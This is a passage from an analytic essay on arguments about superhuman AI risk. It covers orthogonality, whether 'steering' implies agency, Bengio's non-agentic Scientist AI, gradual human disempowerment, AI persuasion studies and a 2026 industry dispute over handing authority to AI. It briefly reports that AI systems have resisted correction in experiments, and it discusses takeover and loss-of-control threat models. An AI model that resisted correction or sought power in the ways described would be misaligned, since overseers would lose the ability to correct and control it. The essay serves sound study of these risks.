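Häggström is right that one meaning of intelligence can support both premises. Intelligence can mean skill at finding means to given goals across a wide range of real situations, including ones that involve people, power supplies and off switches. AlphaGo lacked this range. A machine with it could threaten human control, and the definition does not limit the machine's goals.

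Müller and Cannon treat looking beyond the chessboard and questioning the value of chess as the same ability. But a player can look beyond the board, for example by poisoning an opponent, without asking whether winning matters that much.

This fixes the logic, but the orthogonality thesis is still only a claim about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. Engineers could build a car that only turns left, but we can infer little from that about the cars they actually build. To estimate the risk, we need to know which goals real training methods tend to produce.

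Häggström's paperclip machine also has a single, stable final goal. People are generally intelligent without obviously having one, and he attributes their changes of direction partly to confusion about what they want. An AI system that learned from human writing might be just as unsettled, and reflection could then change its goals for better or worse. Häggström discusses the researcher Stuart Armstrong's idea that a machine's goals might drift until they reach one of a limited number of stable sets. Developers would then have to find out which sets are good for people and start the machine with goals close to one of those.

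### Whether "steering" assumes an agent

Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence as prediction and steering. In *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a January 2026 review of their book for the magazine Reason, Neil Chilson argues that this definition builds the conclusion into the premise. Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute and a former chief technologist of the US Federal Trade Commission, writes that if intelligence includes steering, any sufficiently intelligent system is by definition an agent that shapes the world. But an economist can understand markets without directing them, and Google Maps can predict a journey time without driving the car.

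Yudkowsky and Soares answer in their *If Anyone Builds It* supplement that good prediction itself requires planning. A physicist may have to build an apparatus to test a theory, discover halfway through that it needs stronger magnets, and change the plan. Chilson replies that this only shows that systems without agency can't make certain predictions. A weather model that could run experiments would be more accurate, but that wouldn't let it control the weather.

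Planning an experiment is a kind of steering, but the plan can end once the question is answered, and it doesn't require a lasting preference about what the world should be like. Chilson's distinction is weaker when a forecast can affect the outcome. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if a widely trusted system forecasts 5%, but a 99% chance if the system forecasts 99%, because depositors panic. Either forecast would be correct. The expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 for the 5% forecast and 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 for the 99% forecast. Developers who reward the system for accurate published forecasts would therefore be rewarding it for causing bank failures.

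Still, the definition alone doesn't imply that superhuman AI would cause a catastrophe. Stockfish, a chess program, steers a chessboard without endangering anyone. The definition also doesn't specify which outcomes an intelligent system steers toward, so Yudkowsky and Soares need further premises about its goals and the range of its actions. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, another review of the book, identifies three premises that the book defends at length and two that it barely defends. The first is that a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity if it wanted to, which doesn't establish what it would want.

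Chilson is wrong to say that present language models "do not optimize toward goals and have no ability to act in the world". This is roughly true of a model that has only learned to predict text and is not connected to other software. But developers usually then train models to follow instructions and to produce responses that people rate highly. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that this further training typically makes a model goal-directed.

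Developers also connect models to tools, so the models can act in the world by editing files, sending messages or running programs. In a typical AI agent, a program gives the model a goal. The model writes a command, the program runs it and returns the result, and these steps repeat until the task is done. The agents tested on the Remote Labor Index used professional software in this way.

Chilson says that the parts of agents that set goals and plan use traditional techniques that people can interpret. The program that runs the commands is ordinary code, but the trained model's output usually determines the next step, and reading the code doesn't explain that output.

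### Understanding without goals

Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025 to build a system that understands the world without pursuing goals in it. They describe three components of agency: intelligence, goals and "affordances", meaning the actions open to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome, for example, can be highly intelligent but unable to act. The researchers claim an AI system needs all three to be dangerous in the ways they fear, so removing one would prevent most kinds of loss of control.

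Their proposed system, called Scientist AI, would have no goals and would only give probabilities. One part would generate theories that explain the data, and another would average over the theories to answer questions. Suppose two theories explain the data equally well, and a proposed action has a 10% chance of causing serious harm according to one and no chance according to the other. The system would report 5%. If a company used it to check another AI's actions and rejected any with more than a 1% chance of serious harm, the company would reject this one. A system that used only one theory might pick the one that predicts no chance of harm, and the company would then allow the action.

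Scientist AI would also separate what people say from what is true. From the sentence "AI will never surpass humans", it would learn only that somebody wrote this, and would estimate separately whether the claim is true. Bengio and colleagues hope that this would let it explain human goals without imitating them.

In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues add a safeguard against the problem in the bank example. Developers would train the system on a fixed set of data and would never reward or select a version because of what its published forecasts caused. If two forecasts would each come true once published, separate code would choose between them by criteria that people can inspect. For the bank, the code could choose the 5% forecast because a bank failure does more harm.

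They also prove a limit on the risk, given certain assumptions:

chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

*R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any given level of training error, before training favours some predictors over others. *C* is the most by which training could multiply that share. If one predictor in a million were dangerous and training could multiply the share by 100, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 10,000. The researchers argue that both numbers should be small but don't measure either for a working system. The limit also covers only the predictor's own hidden goals, not honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or agents that people build around the predictor.

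If the design works, a system could become very good at prediction without acquiring goals, which Yudkowsky and Soares doubt. But people could easily add goals to such a system. Scientist AI would supply the probabilities for calculating expected utility, and anyone could add values and a program that carries out the highest-scoring action. Bengio and colleagues warn in their 2025 paper that a user could also turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach a goal, then doing it. Companies would have a commercial reason to do this, since many customers want a system that does the work as well as giving advice. Bengio and colleagues therefore think that technical safeguards would need support from laws and treaties.

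### What the definition contributes

Russell thinks AI researchers went wrong by applying a reasonable definition of human intelligence to machines. People have their own objectives, but a machine gets its objective from someone who may have described it badly. He wants the field to aim for machines that pursue our objectives instead.

That would change what researchers try to build, but redefining the word wouldn't make an existing system safer. If we called a system intelligent only when it had good goals, the delivery system that spends nothing on safety would no longer count as intelligent, but it would cause just as many accidents. Müller and Cannon reject the standard argument about superintelligence, but they accept that very capable instrumental AI could do great, perhaps catastrophic, damage.

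Under Russell's definition, an intelligent system need not have good goals, so its intelligence is no reason to think it safe. The delivery example also shows that greater skill can make a bad objective more harmful. But the argument that superhuman AI is dangerous depends mostly on separate premises: that developers will build systems that act on goals, that those goals will leave out something important, and that the systems will resist correction.

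The evidence for these premises varies. Developers already build and sell agents, so the premise about agency is well supported. Robodebt shows that an organisation can pursue savings while overlooking serious harm, even without AI. AI systems have resisted correction in experiments, but those experiments don't show how often a much more capable system would resist, or whether it would succeed.

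## Whether better decisions would put machines in charge

A machine with bad goals can do serious harm only if it has the power to act on them. According to the displacement argument, machines skilled at making decisions would gain that power, because people would hand over most decisions and machines would take others. Grace gave several reasons to doubt this in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), two years before she co-wrote AI Impacts' statement of the argument. She still thought AI risk was a reasonable concern, but couldn't see how anyone could consider disaster overwhelmingly likely.

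### How much better a machine could be

*The Power of Intelligence* points out that people often assume a superintelligent machine's power would have practically no bounds. Grace guessed that there is a lot of room to improve on human performance overall, but very little in some tasks. The best human solvers of Rubik's cubes hardly ever fail, so a machine can't be much more reliable. Forks may already be 95% as good as they can be, so even a brilliant designer could improve them only slightly. In chaotic systems such as the weather, small errors grow until a forecast is useless.

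Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days. A forecaster whose measurements are 1,000 times as precise can forecast about 20 days further ahead, because the error takes about ten doublings to grow 1,000-fold. Another 20 days would take measurements a million times as precise as the original ones. A more intelligent forecaster might find better ways to measure, but would need the same increases in precision to forecast that much further ahead.

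Grace expected machines to have more room to outperform people where thinking time is the main limit, or where people use clumsy methods, as when they multiply large numbers in their heads. Competitive tasks are harder to classify, because a machine could beat any human lawyer without making trials any better. If prosecutors and defence lawyers both started using superb AI advocates, verdicts might come out much as before.

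The displacement argument, though, may only require machines to be slightly better than people. If a builder always gives the contract to the lowest bidder, a machine that cuts costs by 1% could win every contract. When there is little room to improve on human performance at a task, machines can do only limited good or harm, but they may still replace the people who do it.

### Shared knowledge and individual skill

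Grace also argued that people are powerful mainly because they share discoveries and work together. A genius in the Stone Age might spend all day fetching a pot of water, while a person of average intelligence today can order drinks from across the ocean. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann working on it. A machine somewhat cleverer than any one person therefore shouldn't be able to invent more than a whole society can.

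The best reply is that AI systems can also share knowledge and cooperate. A language model learns from a large part of what people have written, and its developers can run many copies at once. A surgeon needs years to teach her skills to one trainee, but developers can copy a trained model in minutes. Grace accepted that AI systems would probably be better than people at both absorbing knowledge and coordinating. The relevant comparison is then between human society and all AI systems together, and the result depends on how much thinking those systems do and how much of it serves their own goals.

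Her objection still has some force, because much of a person's power comes from what others allow them to do, such as own property, vote, sign contracts and hold office. If AI systems can't do these things, and their earnings go to their owners, they may do brilliant work for years without gaining power. Some knowledge is also missing from the written record, such as the habits factory workers learn from one another.

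Grace's other evidence was that the more intelligent party often doesn't rule the other. Elephants don't rule gnats. People with an IQ of 130, higher than about 98% of the population, earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average intelligence. One might object that people are too alike for such comparisons to reveal much, but Grace replied that in chess, at least, the gap between the best and worst human players is large compared with the gap between an amateur and someone who moves at random.

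Income and IQ are poor measures of power and decision quality, and no person can think thousands of times faster than a rival or work as a million copies. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 essay, adds that powerful people make up for their limits by hiring physicists. But the physicists don't end up in charge, which supports Grace. A president who knows no physics can still dismiss an adviser, ask another physicist for a second opinion and see whether the bomb works. A president who had only one source of advice and couldn't check it would be more like the child who inherits a company in Ajeya Cotra's example. Whether skill turns into power depends heavily on whether the less skilled party can still check the advice and dismiss the adviser.

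### Power and people who use AI

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor took the distinction between intelligence and power further in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that what matters about AI is power, defined as "the ability to modify one's environment". People have gained power mostly through technology, while their brains have hardly changed. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes their forecast that control will stay mainly with people and organisations, and that controlling AI will make up more and more of people's work.

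They think an AI system should be compared with people who use AI, and they see no useful sense in which it is more intelligent than those people. Grace had made a similar point about calculators. Someone quick at mental arithmetic may save money on groceries but has little advantage when choosing a mortgage, because anyone will use a calculator for a decision that large.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that this makes the claim true by definition, since every improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in the person using it. The essay uses the example of chess, where Garry Kasparov promoted teams of a person and a program. He argued until at least 2017 that such teams could beat the best programs, although by about 2013 the person no longer added anything.

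Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a chess player with a strong program can hardly do better than defer to it. They attribute this to the program's speed and expect most tasks to be different. In slides for a talk, included in *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan contrasts chess, where people lack computing power, with medical research, where they lack knowledge. A machine that thinks faster about the same incomplete evidence wouldn't necessarily find a cure.

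In experiments on people and AI working together, the pair did worse on average than the better of the two alone, so adding a person doesn't guarantee a better decision. But someone who doesn't improve the moves can still choose which game to play and when to stop. The chess example doesn't show that people lose this kind of power. Whether they keep it depends on law, ownership and competition.

Narayanan's best example of people keeping their roles is radiology. In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades, and Narayanan says the reason doesn't seem to be that radiologists are better than AI at anything. But radiologists could keep their jobs without making the decisions. One who approved every AI report unread would still be employed,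 much like the Polish clerks who almost never changed the computer's result.

### A prediction about forecasting and persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor made the testable prediction that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at geopolitical forecasting. They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own interests, because they think chance leaves little room to improve on human performance at either task.

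*AI is Not Normal Technology* responds that both halves of the prediction are already failing. On forecasting, it cited an estimate that AI would match superforecasters by mid-2027, and AI seems to have done so early, in the contests of summer 2026. But the prediction was that AI would not outperform people, so a tie doesn't refute it, though a clear lead over a team of superforecasters on new geopolitical questions would.

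The essay also argues that we can't tell from our own results how much of the world is due to chance. Its example is predicting protein structures, where accuracy had stalled at about 40% before DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90%. Like Go, this example shows that a plateau may not be a limit, but elections could still be less predictable than proteins, which fold in much the same way each time.

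The most thorough evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with a person or an AI system, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included world champion debaters, who chose the topics, prepared in advance and could win up to £1,000. The table shows how many more points the AI moved people's views than each group of human persuaders did.

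| Human persuaders | AI's lead |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 4.1 |
| Coached debaters against an AI with human speed and message length | 0.0 |

The last row fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that speed is the main human weakness, but anyone who wants to persuade voters has no reason to slow the AI down. Its usual messages were more than five times as long as the debaters' and arrived almost at once. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted the conversation's persuasive effect better than the number of accurate claims did, and people could hardly tell when a persuader was giving them false information. A system could therefore gain influence over people without judging facts better than they do.

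Among people who rated the policies again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to a level that the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero.

None of this tests whether AI can persuade people to act against their own interests. A further experiment let participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, while professional fundraisers raised them by about 7 pence. Narayanan and Kapoor had already discounted tests of this kind because people often give to charity willingly. *AI is Not Normal Technology* also cites suicides linked to chatbots. These are much closer to the kind of harm in question, but a few cases can't show whether AI is more persuasive than a skilled and malicious person. A study of fraud might show this if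 police records revealed whether scams run by AI take more money per person contacted than scams run by people.

Hackenburg and colleagues also suggest that persuasive AI might benefit whoever can afford the best system, or the company that decides which positions its system will argue for. In either case, people would hold the power even though a machine had the skill, as Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between skill and power allows.

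### Losing influence without a takeover

Narayanan expects AI to transform the economy over decades. According to *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, his comments seem to imply that AI will eventually be able to replace people in much of what they do, in which case "normal" is the wrong word. Slow change wouldn't guarantee that people stay in control. Jan Kulveit and colleagues explain in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) how people could gradually lose their influence even if no machine tried to seize power.

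Companies serve people partly because they need workers and customers, and governments do so partly because they need taxpayers and soldiers. As machines take over these roles, organisations lose less by ignoring people. Competition then favours the organisations that delegate most to machines, which puts pressure on even reluctant leaders to delegate.

For example, suppose companies that let machines make their decisions have 10% of a market, and their sales grow by 10% a year relative to those of companies that keep people in charge.

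| Years | Market share of companies that delegate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 10 | 22% |
| 20 | 43% |
| 30 | 66% |
| 40 | 83% |

No company in this example changes its policy, and the machines need no goals beyond doing their jobs. The shift depends entirely on the growth advantage, so if a tax or a safety rule cancelled that advantage, the share would stay at 10%. Companies in a country with that tax or rule might then lose sales to companies abroad.

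In a milder version of the process, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people might stay rich. They could live on shares, government payments or a universal basic income while wages shrink towards zero as a share of the economy. Output would keep growing, but a growing share of it would go to things like computing centres that serve no human purpose. Even if nobody's standard of living fell, people would have lost the ability to direct the economy towards what they want. Whether that would be a disaster or an acceptable trade-off for comfort depends on one's values.

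Grace pointed out that corporations already pursue goals, can do far more than any individual and don't share everyone's values, yet few people consider them a threat to humanity's existence. One reason may be that corporations consist of people, who can refuse an order, go on strike or talk to a journalist. That restraint would disappear if machines replaced the staff, so the record of corporations is reassuring only while they need employees.

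Bales points out in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that arguments about AI seizing power need to establish that people would lose power as well as that AI would gain it. The same applies to arguments that AI would gain power gradually. Some kinds of power can grow for everyone. If a city lets AI run its traffic lights, drivers may have shorter journeys and no less say over where they go. Other kinds are shares of a fixed total, such as votes on a company's board, where a seat for a machine means one fewer for a person.

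*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that the gradual accounts also assume that AI will progress without interruption. If progress stopped while companies still needed people for a tenth of the important work, the people doing it could have a lot of bargaining power, because the other nine tenths would be useless without them.

A fall in wages as a share of national income would be a warning sign, but weak evidence on its own, because people can also have influence as owners and voters. A better test of whether competition drives delegation would compare similar companies that delegated decisions to machines at different times. If those that kept people in charge longer did just as well, competition would be putting little pressure on that industry to delegate. Researchers could also check whether delegation is reversible. A hospital might switch off its diagnostic system for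 a week to see whether its doctors can manage without it, as airlines check that pilots can land without the autopilot.

The most direct test of the theory would be whether outcomes still follow what people want as machines make more of the decisions. When voters change their minds about housing, for example, budgets and building permits should eventually change too. If that remained true, the theory would be wrong about influence, even if it was right about delegation. The theory would gain support if outcomes drifted furthest from people's wishes where the most decisions had been delegated. But researchers would also have to check where those wishes came from, because a system could make policy match public opinion perfectly by persuading the voters.

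### Calculation and judgement

Even if machines decided better than people, people might still be able to choose whether to let them. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought that for some decisions the machines' skill would not be a reason to give them authority. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning what people typed into questions. He was alarmed by how readily people confided in it, and by psychiatrists who hoped to automate therapy.

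In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum distinguished calculation, which a computer can do because it follows explicit rules, from judgement, which draws on values and on the experience of living a human life. He recalled that John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, had asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer, and had answered "nothing". Weizenbaum thought this missed the point because there are tasks that computers ought not to do, whether or not they can.

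In the bail decisions, estimating the chance that a defendant will miss court is a calculation, and a program did it better than judges. Deciding how high that chance must be to justify jailing someone who hasn't been convicted is a judgement, which records of missed court dates can't settle. Weizenbaum also thought that some understanding of facts about people, such as what a patient's silence means, comes only from living a human life, so his distinction between calculation and judgement isn't the same as the one between fact and value.

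That part of his view can be tested, and it looks weaker than it did in 1976 because language models can now discuss grief or mercy in ways that many people find helpful. His moral claim doesn't depend on how well machines perform, but it still needs a reason. One possible reason is that a defendant deserves a decision from someone who can be held responsible for it. But a defendant whom a careless judge jails by mistake might have preferred an accurate machine.

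Noema's *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* makes a related complaint about the word "superhuman". The essay argues that solving problems faster than people doesn't make a machine more than human, because much of human life, such as playing with a child, isn't a search for the most efficient solution. A parent who let a better player take over would defeat the purpose of playing with the child.

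Political philosophers have debated the same question about human authorities. Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that an authority is normally justified if following it helps people act on the reasons that already apply to them better than relying on their own judgement would. This is why it makes sense to obey an air traffic controller. But Raz made an exception for matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly, and choosing whom to marry is a plausible example. David Estlund objected to rule by experts in *Democratic Authority* (2008) with the question "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?", meaning that knowing better does not by itself give someone the right to rule.

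### The dispute of November 2026

The November 2026 quarrel among AI companies was about these questions. Mills (2026) reported in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. They argue that once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than anyone, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical. They compare this with self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less if statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers.

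The comparison works for cars because nearly everyone wants to arrive alive and the passenger still chooses the destination. Much of government, however, consists of deciding which goals to pursue. It can also be rational to prefer a worse decision that is one's own. Suppose a town's residents value their council's decisions at 80 and would value a machine's at 90. If governing themselves is worth another 15 to them, keeping the council gives them 95, and they should keep it. If it is worth only 5, keeping the council gives them 85, and they should let the machine decide. Calling a refusal irrational assumes that self-government is worth less to them than the 10 points the machine would add.

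Even a town that placed no value on self-government would need to know whether it could take back control from the machine. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the machine's decisions will turn out to be worth −100 instead of 90. If residents could return to the council, whose decisions are worth 80, as soon as they noticed, handing over would be worth about 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 80 = 89, which is better than keeping the council. If they could never go back, it would be worth 0.9 × 90 − 0.1 × 100 = 71, which is worse. The word "safely" in the employees' view therefore matters a great deal, and whether anyone can make a handover safe is a question of fact.

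Executives at rival companies defended human control. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said he wanted people to have "the agency over the future", and Castro reports that he called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". They value human control either in itself or as protection against irreversible mistakes. If control is valuable in itself, no benchmark could refute their position, but they still have to say how many preventable deaths they would accept to keep control. Neither Wang nor Altman does so in the remarks that Mills and Castro quote.

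In a lecture reported in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, criticised the AI industry for largely accepting, as inevitable rather than good, a future in which machines run companies and governments. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes one such person, an employee of a large AI company who said that rule by a benevolent AI was "not my preferred outcome" but that he could see no other option. A prediction that something will happen doesn't imply that anyone should help it along, and someone who is sure of the prediction may stop looking for ways to prevent it.

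Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejected Axios's description of his views, but Axios stood by its report. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he said society should never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called letting AI govern "a terrible idea", the same words Altman used. He distinguishes this from letting AI drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software from start to finish, which he thinks is clearly desirable in many cases and would save lives. He would still accept limits to protect jobs and to stop AI from developing its successors with too little supervision.

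Amodei's earlier remarks mostly fit this distinction. In February he said of life-critical cases that "we really want to turn it over" to AI, but he has also said that people will often want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people, perhaps using principles derived from human values. This idea is harder to place because deciding who gets what is a large part of what governments do.

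He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human agency without building anything different, and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed about the slogans. The companies do all sell systems that take over more and more work. Amodei, Altman and Wang say much the same thing on the central point, which is that AI should not run society.

The remaining question is where to draw the line between doing a task and governing, which requires a value judgement. Amodei's ranking puts self-determination above efficiency without exception, but for tasks he weighs lives saved against jobs lost. A decision therefore gets very different scrutiny depending on whether it counts as a task or as governing. Calculating a welfare debt, for example, looks like a task, but in Australia it also meant that the state demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people, many of whom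 owed nothing.
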